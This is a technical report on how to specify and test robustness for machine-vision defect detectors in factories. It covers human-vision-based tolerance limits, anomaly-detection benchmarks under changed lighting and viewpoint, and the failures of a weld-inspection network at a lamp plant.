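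Hu and colleagues removed the checklist entries that a change to a single image can't represent, such as those about the algorithm, the number of observers and time. This left 954 entries. They then examined 50 image transformations from a software library and a robustness benchmark, and found that 45 could produce a listed hazard. Of these, 31 could vary continuously in strength. They kept one transformation per checklist entry, which left eight.

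A plant can apply the same scheme to its own station. An ageing lamp is a light source with less output, oil mist is a change in the medium, and a misaligned part is a change in the object. The plant should restore the time entries, because vibration during an exposure and dirt buildup over weeks both matter on a production line.

Even a careful list of operating conditions can have gaps. In *Implementing AI vision for Quality Inspection within a Manufacturing Environment*, Wollter Bergman (2021) tested a webcam and off-the-shelf machine-learning software that checked whether assembly workers had closed a clamp. She identified 13 factors and gave most of them a range, such as 95 to 105 cm between camera and clamp. Testing every combination of the levels she chose would have required more than 700,000 set-ups, so she used experiment-design software to select 140 and photographed each one once.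 But for light she gave only the levels "standard" and "brighter", which another engineer couldn't reproduce without a measurement.

Her 13 factors didn't include a second product variant or the slight rotation of the clamps around their tube, and both occurred on the line. The company wanted an error rate below 1%, but on the line the system judged only 94 of 200 clamps correctly. Only 17 of the 200 were the second variant, so it explains little of the failure.

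The ISO draft recommends starting from the intended conditions of use and adding changes later as real data reveal them. Developers cause some of these changes themselves. For example, moving a model to a different processor can alter its numerical precision, and the draft recommends checking robustness again when that happens.

### Using human vision to set the range

A robustness requirement must specify both the type of image change and how much of it a detector should tolerate. Hu and colleagues propose that a change that does not affect a person's decision should not affect the machine's either. Earlier tests mostly used changes too small for people to notice, or changes whose strength researchers had chosen arbitrarily.

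To apply the rule, they needed a scale for how much an image has changed. The setting that produces the change is a poor scale, because brightening a dark photograph makes objects easier to see and brightening a pale one makes them harder to see. They therefore defined the visual change between an original image x and its altered version x′ as

Δv(x, x′) = 0, if people can't see the change or it improves the image

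Δv(x, x′) = 1 − VIF(x, x′), otherwise

Visual information fidelity (VIF) is an image-quality score that equals 1 when the altered image is as good as the original and falls towards 0 as quality worsens. A second measure, the visual signal-to-noise ratio, identifies changes that people can't see. Two altered versions of one car photograph scored 0.507 and 0.985, so the second had lost far more visible information.

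Hu and colleagues then wrote two requirements. Correctness-preservation compares the model's answers with the truth:

m(altered images with Δv ≤ t_c) ≥ m(original images)

Here m is a performance measure such as accuracy, and t_c is the largest visual change that leaves people's accuracy intact.

Prediction-preservation compares the model's answers with its own earlier answers:

s(image pairs with Δv ≤ t_p) ≥ s(image pairs with Δv ≤ ε)

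Here s is the share of pairs in which the original and the altered image receive the same label. The limit t_p is the largest visual change that leaves people's answers as consistent as they are for barely altered images, marked by ε. This requirement takes less work to check because nobody has to label the test images.

A small example in the paper shows that a model can meet correctness-preservation but fail prediction-preservation. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, labelled one of three photographs correctly. It also labelled two of six versions with altered brightness correctly, the same proportion, so it met correctness-preservation. But it gave one of the six a different label from its original, while it did not change the label for any of the three least altered versions, so it failed prediction-preservation.

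About 2,000 people took part in the experiments that set the limits. Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then chose "car" or "not car". No participant saw two versions of the same photograph. For each of the eight transformations, the researchers used 1,000 pairs of original and altered images and collected five judgments on every image. They sorted the pairs by visual change, smoothed the results and used a statistical test to find where people began to do significantly worse.

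| Change | Limit for correctness (t_c) | Limit for prediction (t_p) |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Colour shift (RGB) | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

For frost, a model's accuracy at recognizing cars should not fall when the visual change is at most 0.84, and the share of labels it keeps should not fall when the change is at most 0.91. The limits can differ because changed answers don't always lower overall accuracy. For contrast, people began to change their answers at 0.28, but their overall accuracy held until 0.77, presumably because new mistakes and new correct answers roughly cancelled out. For brightness, the limits in the paper's text, 0.80 and 0.86, are slightly lower than those in its table.

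The limits stayed the same when Hu and colleagues recalculated them from random subsets of the images, but they don't apply to other kinds of images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of very small, blurry pictures, the correctness limit for frost was 0.61. A factory would therefore have to run the experiment on its own images.

None of the 13 image classifiers tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but this doesn't mean all 13 clearly failed. With added noise, ResNet50's accuracy on cars fell from 99.53% to 99.08%, a drop smaller than the uncertainty of 0.61 percentage points (one standard deviation). The test requires no loss even at the pessimistic end of the estimate, which here was a loss of about 1.45 points. Some models trained on larger photographs did slightly better than required on prediction-preservation. Losses on CIFAR-10 were larger, up to 8 points of accuracy when the contrast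 changed.

The two requirements also exposed different weaknesses. Under JPEG compression, one CIFAR-10 model ranked second of seven on correctness-preservation and last on prediction-preservation, so its answers were often right but changed too easily. Existing benchmarks can miss such problems because they test each type of image change at five preset strengths, which are often mostly mild.

Both requirements are relative, which is their main weakness for inspection. In the small example, ResNet50 met one of them while mislabelling two-thirds of the photographs. A broken detector that accepted every part would meet both, because its answers would never change. The method can help the plant decide how wide the operating range should be, but the plant still has to set limits on escapes and false rejects.

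### Does a human baseline suit inspection?

Human performance is a suitable target for defects that anyone can see. If people can tell at a glance from the station's own picture that a clamp is open or a plug is missing, a supplier can hardly excuse a detector that can't. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this target may seem too hard for machines. They suggest that training on images from the whole tolerated range might help, but they didn't test this.

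Many inspection tasks involve much finer defects. If inspectors often miss a hairline crack even in good light, their results have little room to get worse, so an experiment can't show clearly how much change the detector should tolerate. The visual-change score describes the whole image, but the verdict may depend on a few pixels, so a slight blur could erase the crack and barely alter the score. VIF also applies only to changes such as noise, blur, brightness and contrast. It can't measure a 2 mm shift in a part's position, so the limit on movement has to be set in millimetres.

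The experiment also gave people less time and information than an inspector has. Its participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second, while workers at the Siemens plant took about 5 seconds per circuit board. Inspectors can also turn the part in their hands, and some use microscopes. Williamson points out that the eye adapts to very bright and very dark areas, while a fixed camera can't capture both at once. If sunlight from a roof window overexposes half the picture, people looking at the picture won't find a scratch there either, although an inspector holding the part would see it easily. A rule based on the picture would then excuse the detector for missing the scratch. The plant needs better lighting in that case, and a requirement that describes physical conditions makes the supplier responsible for providing it.

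For fine defects, a plant does better to base the operating range on conditions measured on the line and the error limits on what the part has to do in use. A microscope or a functional test can then show which parts are defective. Human judgments of the images are still useful as a warning. If trained inspectors can see a defect in the image and the detector can't, the model probably needs work. If neither can see it, the camera or lighting is the more likely cause.

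### Average and worst conditions

A detector can meet its limit on average and still fail badly in some conditions. Suppose it lets 0.5% of defective parts escape in normal light and 6% when the light drops to 70%, which happens 5% of the time. The average escape rate is 0.78%, below the 1% limit, but the rate in dim light is six times the limit. The sample requirement rules this out by applying its limits "whenever" conditions are within the range.

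A high average score can hide inconsistent performance. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) found that the five best language models got 96% to 98% of simple tasks right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and close variants.

The requirements of Hu and colleagues also use averages. If accuracy falls by 5 points on the most heavily altered tenth of the images, the average falls by only half a point, which is less than the uncertainty in the ResNet50 check.

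A detector's overall escape rate can also change when the mix of parts changes. If the detector finds defects less easily on one part variant, the rate rises when the plant makes more of that variant, even though the detector was designed for every type of part being made. The ISO draft treats this kind of shift as a robustness concern and gives the example of a speech recognizer designed for equal numbers of men and women whose users are 80% men. Setting a separate escape-rate limit for each variant prevents a low overall rate from hiding a high rate on a difficult variant.

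Worst-condition limits are expensive to test, however, because each condition needs its own test parts, including hundreds of defective ones to support an escape limit of 1%. When engineers test dozens of conditions, the worst result will also look bad partly by chance, and they may spend heavily on conditions that the line reaches once a year. A plant can compromise by setting different limits for different parts of the range, as the ISO draft allows. It might require at most 1% escapes between 85% and 115% of nominal light and at most 2% in the rest of the range, provided it can accept 2% for as long as the light stays in that outer range.

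### Beyond the operating range

No operating range covers every condition, so the sample requirement ends with a signal to the operator when conditions leave the range. Under the ISO draft, organisational measures of this kind count as a way to achieve robustness. Engineers must also test how well the station detects these departures, so the requirement needs limits on how often the station misses a real departure and how often it gives a false alarm.

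The model's own confidence is a poor basis for this signal, since Mascha's network gave confident wrong answers on points far from its training data. Direct measurements are safer where they exist. A sensor or a grey reference patch in the camera's view can reveal changes in the lighting, and the software can measure the position of the part's edge. These measurements can miss changes that nobody foresaw, such as a new oil on the parts, so a general check for unfamiliar images is still useful even if it is less dependable.

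Someone also has to inspect the parts while the signal is on. If conditions on the example line are outside the range 10% of the time, inspectors have to check 10,000 parts a day by hand, which takes about 14 hours. A supplier can make almost any robustness requirement easy to meet by narrowing the range, but this leaves more parts to inspect by hand. Before agreeing to a range, a plant should measure how much its light and part positions vary and specify the share of production time the range must cover.

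### Natural change and deliberate attack

An attacker looks for the model's weaknesses, whereas a failing lamp changes the image without regard to them. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. The fast gradient sign method, a common technique, calculates whether making each pixel brighter or darker would increase the model's error, then moves every pixel a small step in that direction. Projected gradient descent repeats the process in smaller steps. Testers limit the size of the change and count how many images the model then gets wrong.

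Because an attack searches for the most damaging change, a model that performs well in dim light can still fail against an alteration that people can't see. Resistance to attack doesn't guarantee robustness to natural change either. Hu and colleagues tested RLAT, a CIFAR-10 model trained on adversarially altered images. It lost 8.0 points of accuracy under changes in contrast, while a model with standard training lost 1.4. RLAT also did worse under frost and changes in brightness, but slightly better under JPEG compression, where it lost 4.8 points and the standard model lost 5.9.

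Mathematical proof can offer stronger assurance than testing, but it usually covers very little. Engineers can sometimes use the formal methods in the 2023 ISO standard to prove that a network gives the same answer for every permitted alteration of one image, such as every rotation of a car photograph by up to 5 degrees. The proof applies only to that image, so a plant that proves its detector rejects one photographed scratch at every permitted brightness still has no proof that it will reject a different scratch. Proving the same for all possible images is harder because engineers first have to define which combinations of pixels count as meaningful images.

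An attacker would need access to the camera, the network or the inspection computer to alter a factory's images, and could often use that access to change the inspection threshold more easily. Most plants can therefore deal with such attacks mainly by controlling access, and focus their robustness testing on variation in lighting, position and parts. The risk is greater when a customer's detector inspects parts from an outside supplier, because the supplier handles the parts and may gain from disguising a defect. A plant that inspects outside parts should include deliberately disguised defects in its tests and state a separate escape limit for them.

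## How much do detectors lose when imaging conditions change?

A plant that writes a robustness requirement needs to know what current models can achieve. Researchers measure the loss by training a model on images taken under one set of conditions and testing it on images taken under other conditions or altered in software. The results range from almost no loss to complete failure, depending on the model, the kind of change and how the testers calculate the score. Most of these studies report AUROC as a percentage, so a score of 50 is no better than chance.

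### Harder parts or changed conditions?

MVTec AD, which the machine-vision company MVTec published in 2019, has long been the standard test for anomaly detectors. It covers 15 kinds of object and texture, with laboratory defects and uniform lighting. The best models, including GLASS, now reach an AUROC of about 99.9 on it. When Baitieva and colleagues trained GLASS on images of the Valeo component, its AUROC was 79.2, and it passed only 10.3% of good parts at a 2% escape rate. PatchCore had the highest AUROC on those images, 88.0, but passed only 16.5% of good parts at the same escape rate.

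This gap mainly shows that the Valeo task is harder. It doesn't measure robustness to changed conditions, because the models were trained and tested on Valeo images.

*Reproducing INP-Former* (Liang and Osorio Rivera, 2026) reports figures that help separate the effect of changed lighting from that of harder products. INP-Former, a recent anomaly detector, scored 99.7 on MVTec AD but 63.4 on the public test images of MVTec AD 2, a newer collection with eight harder products and several kinds of lighting. Under the regular lighting alone it scored 68.2, so changed lighting accounts for about 5 of the 36 points between the two collections.

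### Images altered in software

Baitieva and colleagues also ran a direct test of changed conditions. They trained eight models on unaltered images of 12 products, then altered the test images. Each one received one or two random changes from three groups:

- blur or noise, to imitate camera motion and a poor sensor
- shadows or altered colour and brightness, to imitate changes in lighting
- cropping, a skewed perspective or rotation by up to 5 degrees, to imitate a displaced camera

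They ran a second test on AeBAD, a set of aero-engine blade photographs with real changes in background, lighting or camera angle. The table gives each model's AUROC in both tests.

| Model | 12 products, unaltered | 12 products, altered in software | AeBAD, same conditions | AeBAD, changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 91.6 | 74.4 | 71.9 | 70.3 |
| MMR | 91.2 | 65.2 | 84.8 | 81.8 |
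| RD4AD | 90.7 | 48.6 | 80.7 | 77.0 |
| CSFlow | 87.9 | 59.4 | 63.7 | 56.3 |
| MSFlow | 87.9 | 53.6 | 62.2 | 50.7 |
| GLASS | 86.3 | 55.9 | 72.7 | 55.6 |
| SimpleNet | 80.7 | 56.5 | 60.4 | 52.1 |
| DRAEM | 77.6 | 52.4 | 59.6 | 54.8 |

RD4AD was nearly as good as PatchCore on unaltered images but no better than chance on altered ones. Baitieva and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the pretrained network both models use to describe images, since PatchCore skips the network's earliest layer and RD4AD doesn't.

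The loss is even clearer in the share of good parts that pass at a 2% escape rate, which fell from 40.9% to 14.2% for PatchCore and from 44.7% to 2.0% for RD4AD. These figures still understate the loss, because the calculation chooses a new threshold for the altered images. *ShiftSplit-AD* (Muhamath, 2026) kept the threshold fixed in a small test on one product, the bottles in MVTec AD. A threshold that rejected 5% of good bottles in clean images rejected all of them in images with added noise, although AUROC on the noisy images was still 73.

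Real changes appear to do less harm than simulated ones partly because many models scored so low on AeBAD to begin with that they had few points to lose. Guessing scores 50, so a fairer measure is the share of the score above 50 that a model loses. By that measure, PatchCore still lost much less on AeBAD (7%) than in the software test (41%). GLASS lost 75% on AeBAD and 84% in the software test, and MSFlow lost more than 90% in both.

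Researchers also choose how severe a simulated change is. Parts held in a good fixture may never rotate by 5 degrees, and few lines have lighting that brightens or dims by half from one part to the next. Simulated changes can also be too mild, because software leaves out effects such as the glare that appears when a lamp moves. Pemula, Zhang and Dabeer (2025) argue in *Robust AD* that synthetic changes often fail to capture the complexity of real ones. The software results are therefore better for finding fragile models than for predicting how much performance a detector will lose in a particular plant.

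### Scores that overlap and scores that move

Another difference is that the software test mixes all the changes in one set of images, while the AeBAD figure is an average over three kinds of change. Mixing matters because a change in conditions can worsen a detector's performance in two ways, which need different fixes.

Suppose three good parts score 1, 2 and 3 in normal light and three defective ones score 4, 5 and 6. A threshold of 3.5 sorts them perfectly. In dim light, every score rises by 10. AUROC for the dim images alone is still 100, but the threshold of 3.5 rejects every part. In a test that mixes both lighting conditions, good parts in dim light (11 to 13) score higher than defective parts in normal light (4 to 6), and AUROC falls to 75. Using a separate threshold of 13.5 for dim light sorts all the parts correctly again.

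Now suppose that in dim light the good parts score 1, 3 and 5 and the defective ones 2, 4 and 6. AUROC for the dim images alone is 67. No threshold can separate the two groups, because moving a threshold doesn't change the order of the scores.

Efe and Temizel (2026), in *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, measured both effects. They used MVTec LOCO, a collection of five products with logical defects, such as a missing or extra part. Each test image either stayed as it was, became 20%, 40% or 60% darker, or shrank by 5%, 10% or 15% as if the camera had moved back. They assigned these seven conditions at random, calculated one AUROC for the whole mixture, and averaged the result over 100 random assignments. They then split the loss:

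A_clean − A_mixed = (A_clean − A_alone) + (A_alone − A_mixed)

A_clean is the AUROC on unaltered images, and A_mixed is the AUROC on the mixture. A_alone is the average AUROC when each of the six altered conditions is tested separately. The first bracket is the loss within conditions, where the scores of good and defective parts overlap more. The second is the loss between conditions, where the scores shift from one condition to another.

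| Detector | Unaltered | Each condition alone | Mixed | Loss within conditions | Loss between conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSAD | 97.7 | 75.0 | 68.1 | 22.7 | 6.9 |
| SALAD | 96.4 | 85.6 | 62.3 | 10.8 | 23.3 |
| LogSAD | 89.2 | 77.5 | 73.9 | 11.7 | 3.6 |
| PatchCore | 75.4 | 68.3 | 65.7 | 7.1 | 2.6 |

CSAD and SALAD were the two best detectors on unaltered images, but they lost the most accuracy when imaging conditions changed. SALAD's loss came mostly from its scores shifting between conditions, so setting a separate threshold for each condition could recover much of it. CSAD's loss came mostly from overlap between the scores of normal and anomalous images, which separate thresholds can't fix. Its AUROC within the altered conditions averaged only 75.0.

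Separate thresholds also require the station to identify which condition applies, so they work only for changes that someone has foreseen and can measure. For losses within a single condition, Efe and Temizel recommend keeping the lighting and camera setup as close as possible to those used in training.

A 60% loss of light is well outside the range most plants would accept, so the test is harsh in that respect. It is also lenient, because darkening an image in software doesn't fully imitate a dimmer lamp. SALAD had a further advantage because it takes a map of the product's components as one of its inputs, and Efe and Temizel had only the maps made from the unaltered images.

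### Real changes in light, background and viewpoint

The AeBAD average combines three kinds of change whose effects differ widely. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (Diaz-Bone, Caraballo and colleagues, 2026) lists the results for each kind. PatchCore scored 75.2 under the training conditions, 74.1 with new backgrounds and 74.6 with new lighting, but only 60.1 from new viewpoints. Reverse Distillation, the method behind RD4AD, scored 82.4 under the training conditions and 71.9 from new viewpoints. Its score rose to 85.5 under new lighting, so the sets of test images probably also differ in difficulty.

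Detectors lose more when the viewpoint changes, as expected, since the visible shape of the part changes too. The loss isn't inevitable, though. MiniMaxAD scored 86.3 under the training conditions and 86.9 from new viewpoints. A station can mostly avoid viewpoint changes by holding the part and camera firmly, but that isn't possible with a camera on a robot arm.

Changing the background lowered scores more in another test by Diaz-Bone and colleagues, who replaced the plain backgrounds of ten MVTec AD objects with random textures. The average scores of six detectors fell by about 2 to 17 points. U-Flow lost the least and MMR the most, although MMR was designed to cope with changed conditions. An inspection station can usually avoid this loss easily by keeping the background plain or cropping it out.

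Pemula and colleagues built RobustAD to measure such losses on real photographs, with controlled changes in lighting, position, background and other factors. They also proposed a metric, the Average Relative Drop, which gives the loss under changed conditions as a share of performance under the training conditions. A buyer can use it to compare how well models keep their performance but, like any measure of the drop alone, it ignores the starting level. It also understates the loss when the score is AUROC, because guessing already scores 50. A fall from 80 to 65 is a relative drop of 19%, but it removes half of the model's advantage over guessing. Efe and Temizel avoid this understatement by dividing the loss by the number of points the original score is above 50.

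*Renormaly* (Cao, Nghiem and colleagues, 2026) tested seven detectors on RobustAD, which covers metal parts, circuit boards and piled bags. Each product has one set of images taken under the training conditions and five or six sets taken under other conditions. The table shows average AUROC over all these sets, first when the detectors had no images from the new conditions and then when they had one or four images of good parts from those conditions.

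| Detector | MVTec AD | RobustAD, no new images | RobustAD, one new image | RobustAD, four new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 99.1 | 70.8 | 78.6 | 84.8 |
| ADShift | 97.0 | 71.3 | 81.9 | 85.8 |
| FiCo | 97.7 | 68.9 | 83.0 | 86.6 |
| INP-Former | 99.6 | 74.6 | 81.8 | 86.7 |
| Dinomaly | 99.7 | 73.4 | 80.9 | 88.5 |
| RAD | 99.6 | 73.9 | 80.5 | 88.7 |
| Renormaly | 99.2 | 85.4 | 88.2 | 91.3 |

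Six of the seven detectors score between 69 and 75 without new images, even though all of them reach at least 97 on MVTec AD. ADShift and FiCo were designed for changed conditions but do no better than the others.

Renormaly, the method that Cao and colleagues propose, alters its training images, for example by changing their brightness or background, and records how the model's numerical description of each image shifts. When a test image's description has shifted unusually far in the same directions, Renormaly reduces that shift before scoring the part. It looks for shifts across most of the image, because a change in light affects nearly every area while a scratch affects only a few. This correction added 2.4 points on RobustAD. The underlying detector scored 83.0 without it, so most of Renormaly's lead came from a better starting model.

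This kind of correction can also remove evidence of defects. Muhamath's filter, which works on a related principle, reduced false rejects on the noisy bottles from 100% to 5%, but it lowered AUROC from 98.9 to 91.3 on clean images of four other products.

### New reference images

In the RobustAD table, a few new images improved results, which suggests a simpler repair. PatchCore and similar detectors compare each part with stored descriptions of good ones, so a new lamp can make a much bigger difference than a defect does.

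Cao and colleagues tested this explanation by changing only the stored reference. They used four pretrained networks to describe the images and looked at every RobustAD condition in which a detector had lost at least 5 points. For each, they rebuilt the reference from 16 images of good parts taken under the new condition. They also gave the original reference 16 extra images, so that the gain could not come simply from having more data. The share of the loss recovered is

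φ = (A_ref − A_t) / (A_s − A_t)

where A_s is the AUROC under the original conditions, A_t is the AUROC under the new conditions with the old reference, and A_ref is the AUROC there with the new reference. The median of φ was between 0.93 and 0.99 for the four networks, and φ was at least one half in 39 of the 40 cases.

Each of these AUROCs covers a single condition, so a new threshold can't repair the losses. New reference images could repair them because they change the order of the scores. Losses within a condition are therefore more repairable than Efe and Temizel's advice implies, at least for detectors that compare images with a stored reference. Nobody has shown that the same repair works for CSAD.

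The repair must fail when the change in imaging conditions destroys information about defects. Cao and colleagues prove that a change destroys no such information if it acts on the description of every image in the same reversible way. Under some simplifying assumptions, information is lost only when the change varies from image to image and resembles the difference between good and defective parts. A lamp that is always 20% dimmer should therefore be easier to correct for than reflections that fall in a different place on each part and look like scratches.

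Correcting for a planned change, such as a new lamp, takes little work. An engineer photographs a few parts that inspectors have confirmed as good and adds the images to the reference. If the change is unplanned, the detector keeps using the old reference until someone notices that conditions have changed.

### Training with artificial defects

Efe and Temizel tried to avoid comparison with a stored reference altogether. Their classifier learns from both good images and artificial defects, in five steps:

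1. A person describes a correct product. In one of the five products, for example, each of 15 compartments must hold exactly one pushpin.
2. A language model, GPT-5, proposes 20 ways to break the description and writes an editing instruction for each, such as adding a second pushpin to one compartment.
3. An image-editing model applies one instruction to each photograph of a good product.
4. People check the edited images with the help of another model and discard the failures.
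5. A classifier learns to distinguish the good images from the various kinds of edited ones.

The classifier gives each test image a probability for each class, and the defect score is 1 minus the total probability of the good classes. Each edited image normally has the same lighting and camera position as its original, so the classifier can learn how defects change an image without learning to treat unusual lighting as a defect.

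On the mixture of seven conditions, its AUROC fell only from 94.9 to 94.1. That result alone is weak evidence of robustness, because the training had included darker and smaller versions of the images in the same ranges as the test. Efe and Temizel therefore trained a second version without any changes in brightness or size. It scored 93.2 on unaltered images and 92.5 on the mixture. Its lowest score on any single condition was 91.0, for the 15% reduction in size.

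This is strong evidence that the classifier can handle these two changes, but the reason is less clear. Its training still included blur and noise, and it uses DINOv3, a large recent pretrained network. CSAD and SALAD ran with their published models, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the method from that of the network. The network may matter a lot. In the RobustAD cases with clear losses, Cao and colleagues' DINOv3-based detector lost 20 points on average, while the other three lost 40 to 45.

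Even the better version of the classifier was also 2.8 points worse than CSAD on unaltered images, so a plant with very steady conditions may do better with CSAD. Efe and Temizel didn't test scratches or other surface damage, and they didn't separately measure how well the classifier catches types of defect that the language model never proposed.

### One threshold under changing light

Most of these studies use AUROC, which needs no threshold. *From Benchmarks to Reality* (Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) describes VAND 3.0, a 2025 competition that did require one. Participants had six weeks to build detectors for MVTec AD 2, a dataset of eight products, each photographed under four to six kinds of lighting. The organizers kept the answers for two test sets secret and limited each account to two submissions a week, to discourage tuning on the test images. One test set has the same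 lighting as the training images, and the other shows the same scenes with lighting chosen at random for each image.

Participants had to mark the defective pixels, and the organizers scored the result as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of marked pixels that are defective, and recall is the share of defective pixels that the model marked. The table shows the two best entries and four older models, with F1 as a percentage.

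| Model | Training lighting | Mixed lighting | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISVL (winner) | 53.8 | 51.4 | 4.4% |
| RoBiS (second) | 51.0 | 46.5 | 8.8% |
| MSFlow | 21.8 | 9.0 | 58.7% |
| RD | 18.1 | 16.7 | 7.7% |
| EfficientAD | 15.4 | 8.0 | 48.1% |
| PatchCore | 3.7 | 3.4 | 8.1% |

PatchCore's relative drop is smaller than that of the second-placed entry, although it is almost useless under both kinds of lighting.

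The threshold probably explains much of PatchCore's poor result. Liang and Osorio Rivera list scores from the same hidden tests on a measure that averages, over many thresholds, how much of each defective area a model covers while wrongly marking no more than 5% of pixels. At the lower of two image resolutions and under the training lighting, PatchCore scored 28.8 on this measure and EfficientAD 30.8, but on F1, which requires a single threshold, EfficientAD scored four times as high as PatchCore.

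The winning entries show that losses from changed lighting can be small. Several entries trained on images with artificially varied lighting. This is sensible for a product, but it complicates the comparison because developers can see examples of the changed lighting in advance in the public part of MVTec AD 2. All the entries used large images and large pretrained networks, and none reported its speed or memory use. A station with half a second per part may not be able to run them. VAND 4.0, the 2026 competition, used MVTec AD 2 again for its industrial track and added a prize for efficiency.

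A detector can reject a scratched part after finding only a piece of the scratch, so a pixel F1 of 54% doesn't mean that it misjudges half the parts. Liang and Osorio Rivera scored INP-Former on whole images. Compared with regular lighting, underexposure lowered AUROC by 4.0 points, while overexposure raised it by 1.1. One change that affected only the glass vials raised it by 12.0.

Such gains are probably noise. Each product has 15 defective images and only 4 to 12 good ones per kind of lighting. If one of four good images scores above every defective image, AUROC drops by 25 points. The averages over eight products are steadier, but they come from a single training run.

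### One product in three colour profiles

The Los Alamos images (the BowTie dataset) show how much results can vary even for one kind of part. The trays in the images fall into three groups with different colours, which Szklarzewski and colleagues call colour profiles. They trained 19 anomaly detectors separately on each profile and tested them on other images with the same profile. The score is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for good and defective parts, where 1 is perfect.

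| Model | Profile 1 | Profile 2 | Profile 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientAD | 0.872 | 0.760 | 0.716 |
| CFlow | 0.863 | 0.170 | 0.721 |
| PatchCore | 0.817 | 0.500 | 0.820 |
| Dinomaly | 0.861 | 0.712 | 0.744 |

CFlow's score fell from 0.863 to 0.170 when the colours changed, but a separate model was trained for each version. The drop shows that a method that works for one version of a product may fail on another, even after retraining. It does not show how well a single trained model handles a change in colour.

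CFlow almost certainly rejected every part in the second profile's test set, which contains 39 good parts and 10 defective ones. A detector that does this gets an F1 of 0.339 for defective parts and 0 for good ones, which average 0.170. Those are exactly CFlow's scores. GANomaly's score of 0.236 on the first profile matches the same behaviour. A plant would notice this failure within minutes, but it might not notice a detector that accepts a few more defective parts than before.

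Small changes in data preparation had large effects. When Szklarzewski and colleagues converted the images to greyscale, CFlow's score rose by 0.558 on the second profile and fell by 0.440 on the first. They also removed training images that at least six models had flagged as suspicious. CFlow's score then rose to 0.531 on the second profile but fell from 0.721 to 0.309 on the third.

The ranking of the models is uncertain because there are so few test parts. The second profile has only ten defective parts, so each one a model misses adds 10 percentage points to its escape rate. Even a model that caught all ten could have a true escape rate of about 26%. These tests can identify a model that performs very badly, but they can't confirm that a good one meets a 1% limit. They also compare fixed sets of images, so they don't measure how performance changes over months on a running line.

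### Vision-language models

Vision-language models learn from images paired with text, so they can apply general knowledge to a product they have seen only a few times. On *Real-IAD Variety*, a dataset with 160 kinds of product, conventional detectors that handle many products with one model lost 10% to 20% of their performance when the number of products rose from 30 to 160, while vision-language models that need few or no example images held steady. This result matters to a plant with many part variants, but the comparison doesn't test changes in lighting.

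VAND 3.0 had a second track for such models, which were given between one and eight good images of each MVTec LOCO product. The winner, FastLogSAD, averaged an F1 of 93.6% for whole images, with 92.9% from a single example and 94.6% from eight. WinCLIP, an older vision-language method, averaged 78.0%, barely above the 77.3% of a random model. Most of the test images are defective, so rejecting every image gives a high F1.

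The track didn't change the imaging conditions, but FastLogSAD builds on LogSAD, which lost 15.3 points of AUROC in Efe and Temizel's test. They also tested AnomalyCLIP, a 2024 model that needs no example images of the product. It scored 57.3 on unaltered images, already close to the chance level of 50, and 54.3 on the mixture. Neither result is much evidence of how the far stronger general-purpose models of late 2026 would perform. Efe and Temizel used models of that general kind only to prepare training images, so the models didn't have to run at line speed.

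Heckler-Kram and colleagues warn that nobody can check whether these large models were trained on MVTec LOCO images. If they were, their scores may partly reflect memorization. A plant can get a fairer result by testing the models on its own unpublished images, including some taken in the worst lighting expected there.

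## Why do good test results fail to predict performance on the line?

Researchers in the studies above knew which conditions they had changed, but on a production line conditions can change without warning. The usual test can't reveal such a change because the test data come from the same collection as the training data. Two manufacturing cases, at the lamp maker Osram and at Siemens, show how a model can pass such a test and still be unfit for use.

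### A weld station at a lamp plant

Osram's plant in Herbrechtingen, Germany, makes halogen lamps for car headlights. In each lamp, a laser welds an electrode to a contact fin, and a camera checks the weld. Customers expect no faulty lamps. Mascha describes images with poor lighting, many reflections and electrodes that bend in many ways.

The original software looked for edges and compared them with stored patterns. Reflections created false edges, so the software rejected many good welds and, worse, accepted many defective ones. Its developer called it "basically a random number generator". Nobody trusted it, and people had to look at every part again.

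Mascha replaced the rules with a ResNet neural network that sorted each image into "OK" or "defect". It had only two classes because nobody could list all the possible defects at the start. A process engineer labelled 5,000 images taken over three days. The network reached nearly 100% accuracy on validation images and then ran on the line alongside the old software.

Its performance soon fell, and it missed critical defects. Mascha gives five causes:

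- **New defects.** The first images included many welds with a bead of excess metal. After a month, welds with two beads appeared, and the network misclassified them. It also failed on other defects that the first images didn't cover.
- **Shifted positions.** Mechanical influences moved the weld within the image. Operators saw similar pictures receive different scores and couldn't tell why. Training on artificially altered copies of the images fixed the errors, but the operators' confidence stayed low.
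- **Unusable images.** Some pictures were overexposed or blurred. The network tended to accept these parts when the station should have sorted them out.
- **Changing light.** The lamp was unstable, and images varied much more over several weeks than over a few days. The plant had to label new images from a longer period.
- **A changed standard.** People's idea of an acceptable weld changed during the project, so some "defect" labels had to become "OK" and the reverse.

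More images from the same three days would have done little about most of these problems. If a defect occurs at random in one part in 5,000, the chance that 5,000 random images contain no example is

(1 − 1/5,000)^5,000 ≈ 37%

With 50,000 images, the chance of missing the defect is almost zero. But if the defect appears only after a machine has worn for a month, images collected over three days will miss it, however many there are.

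In *VMLC*, an earlier paper on the same station, Mascha (2023) reports that a network trained on about 14,700 images, about 4% of which showed defects, failed on the double beads and the shifted position. The two accounts therefore differ on whether these failures came before or after the plant enlarged its training set. If they came after, nearly three times as many images were still not enough to prevent them.

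The same paper measures how much a change of position can reduce the network's accuracy. On unaltered test images, the network caught 94.4% of defective welds and accepted 99.9% of good ones. Mascha then shifted and rotated the images by amounts that changed at random during the test. With no correction, the network caught only 53.7% of the defective welds and accepted 76.4% of the good ones. The test was severe, since the average distortion was equivalent to moving the picture by about a seventh of its width. The station became reliable after about a year of monitoring and retraining.

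### Why the network was confident in its mistakes

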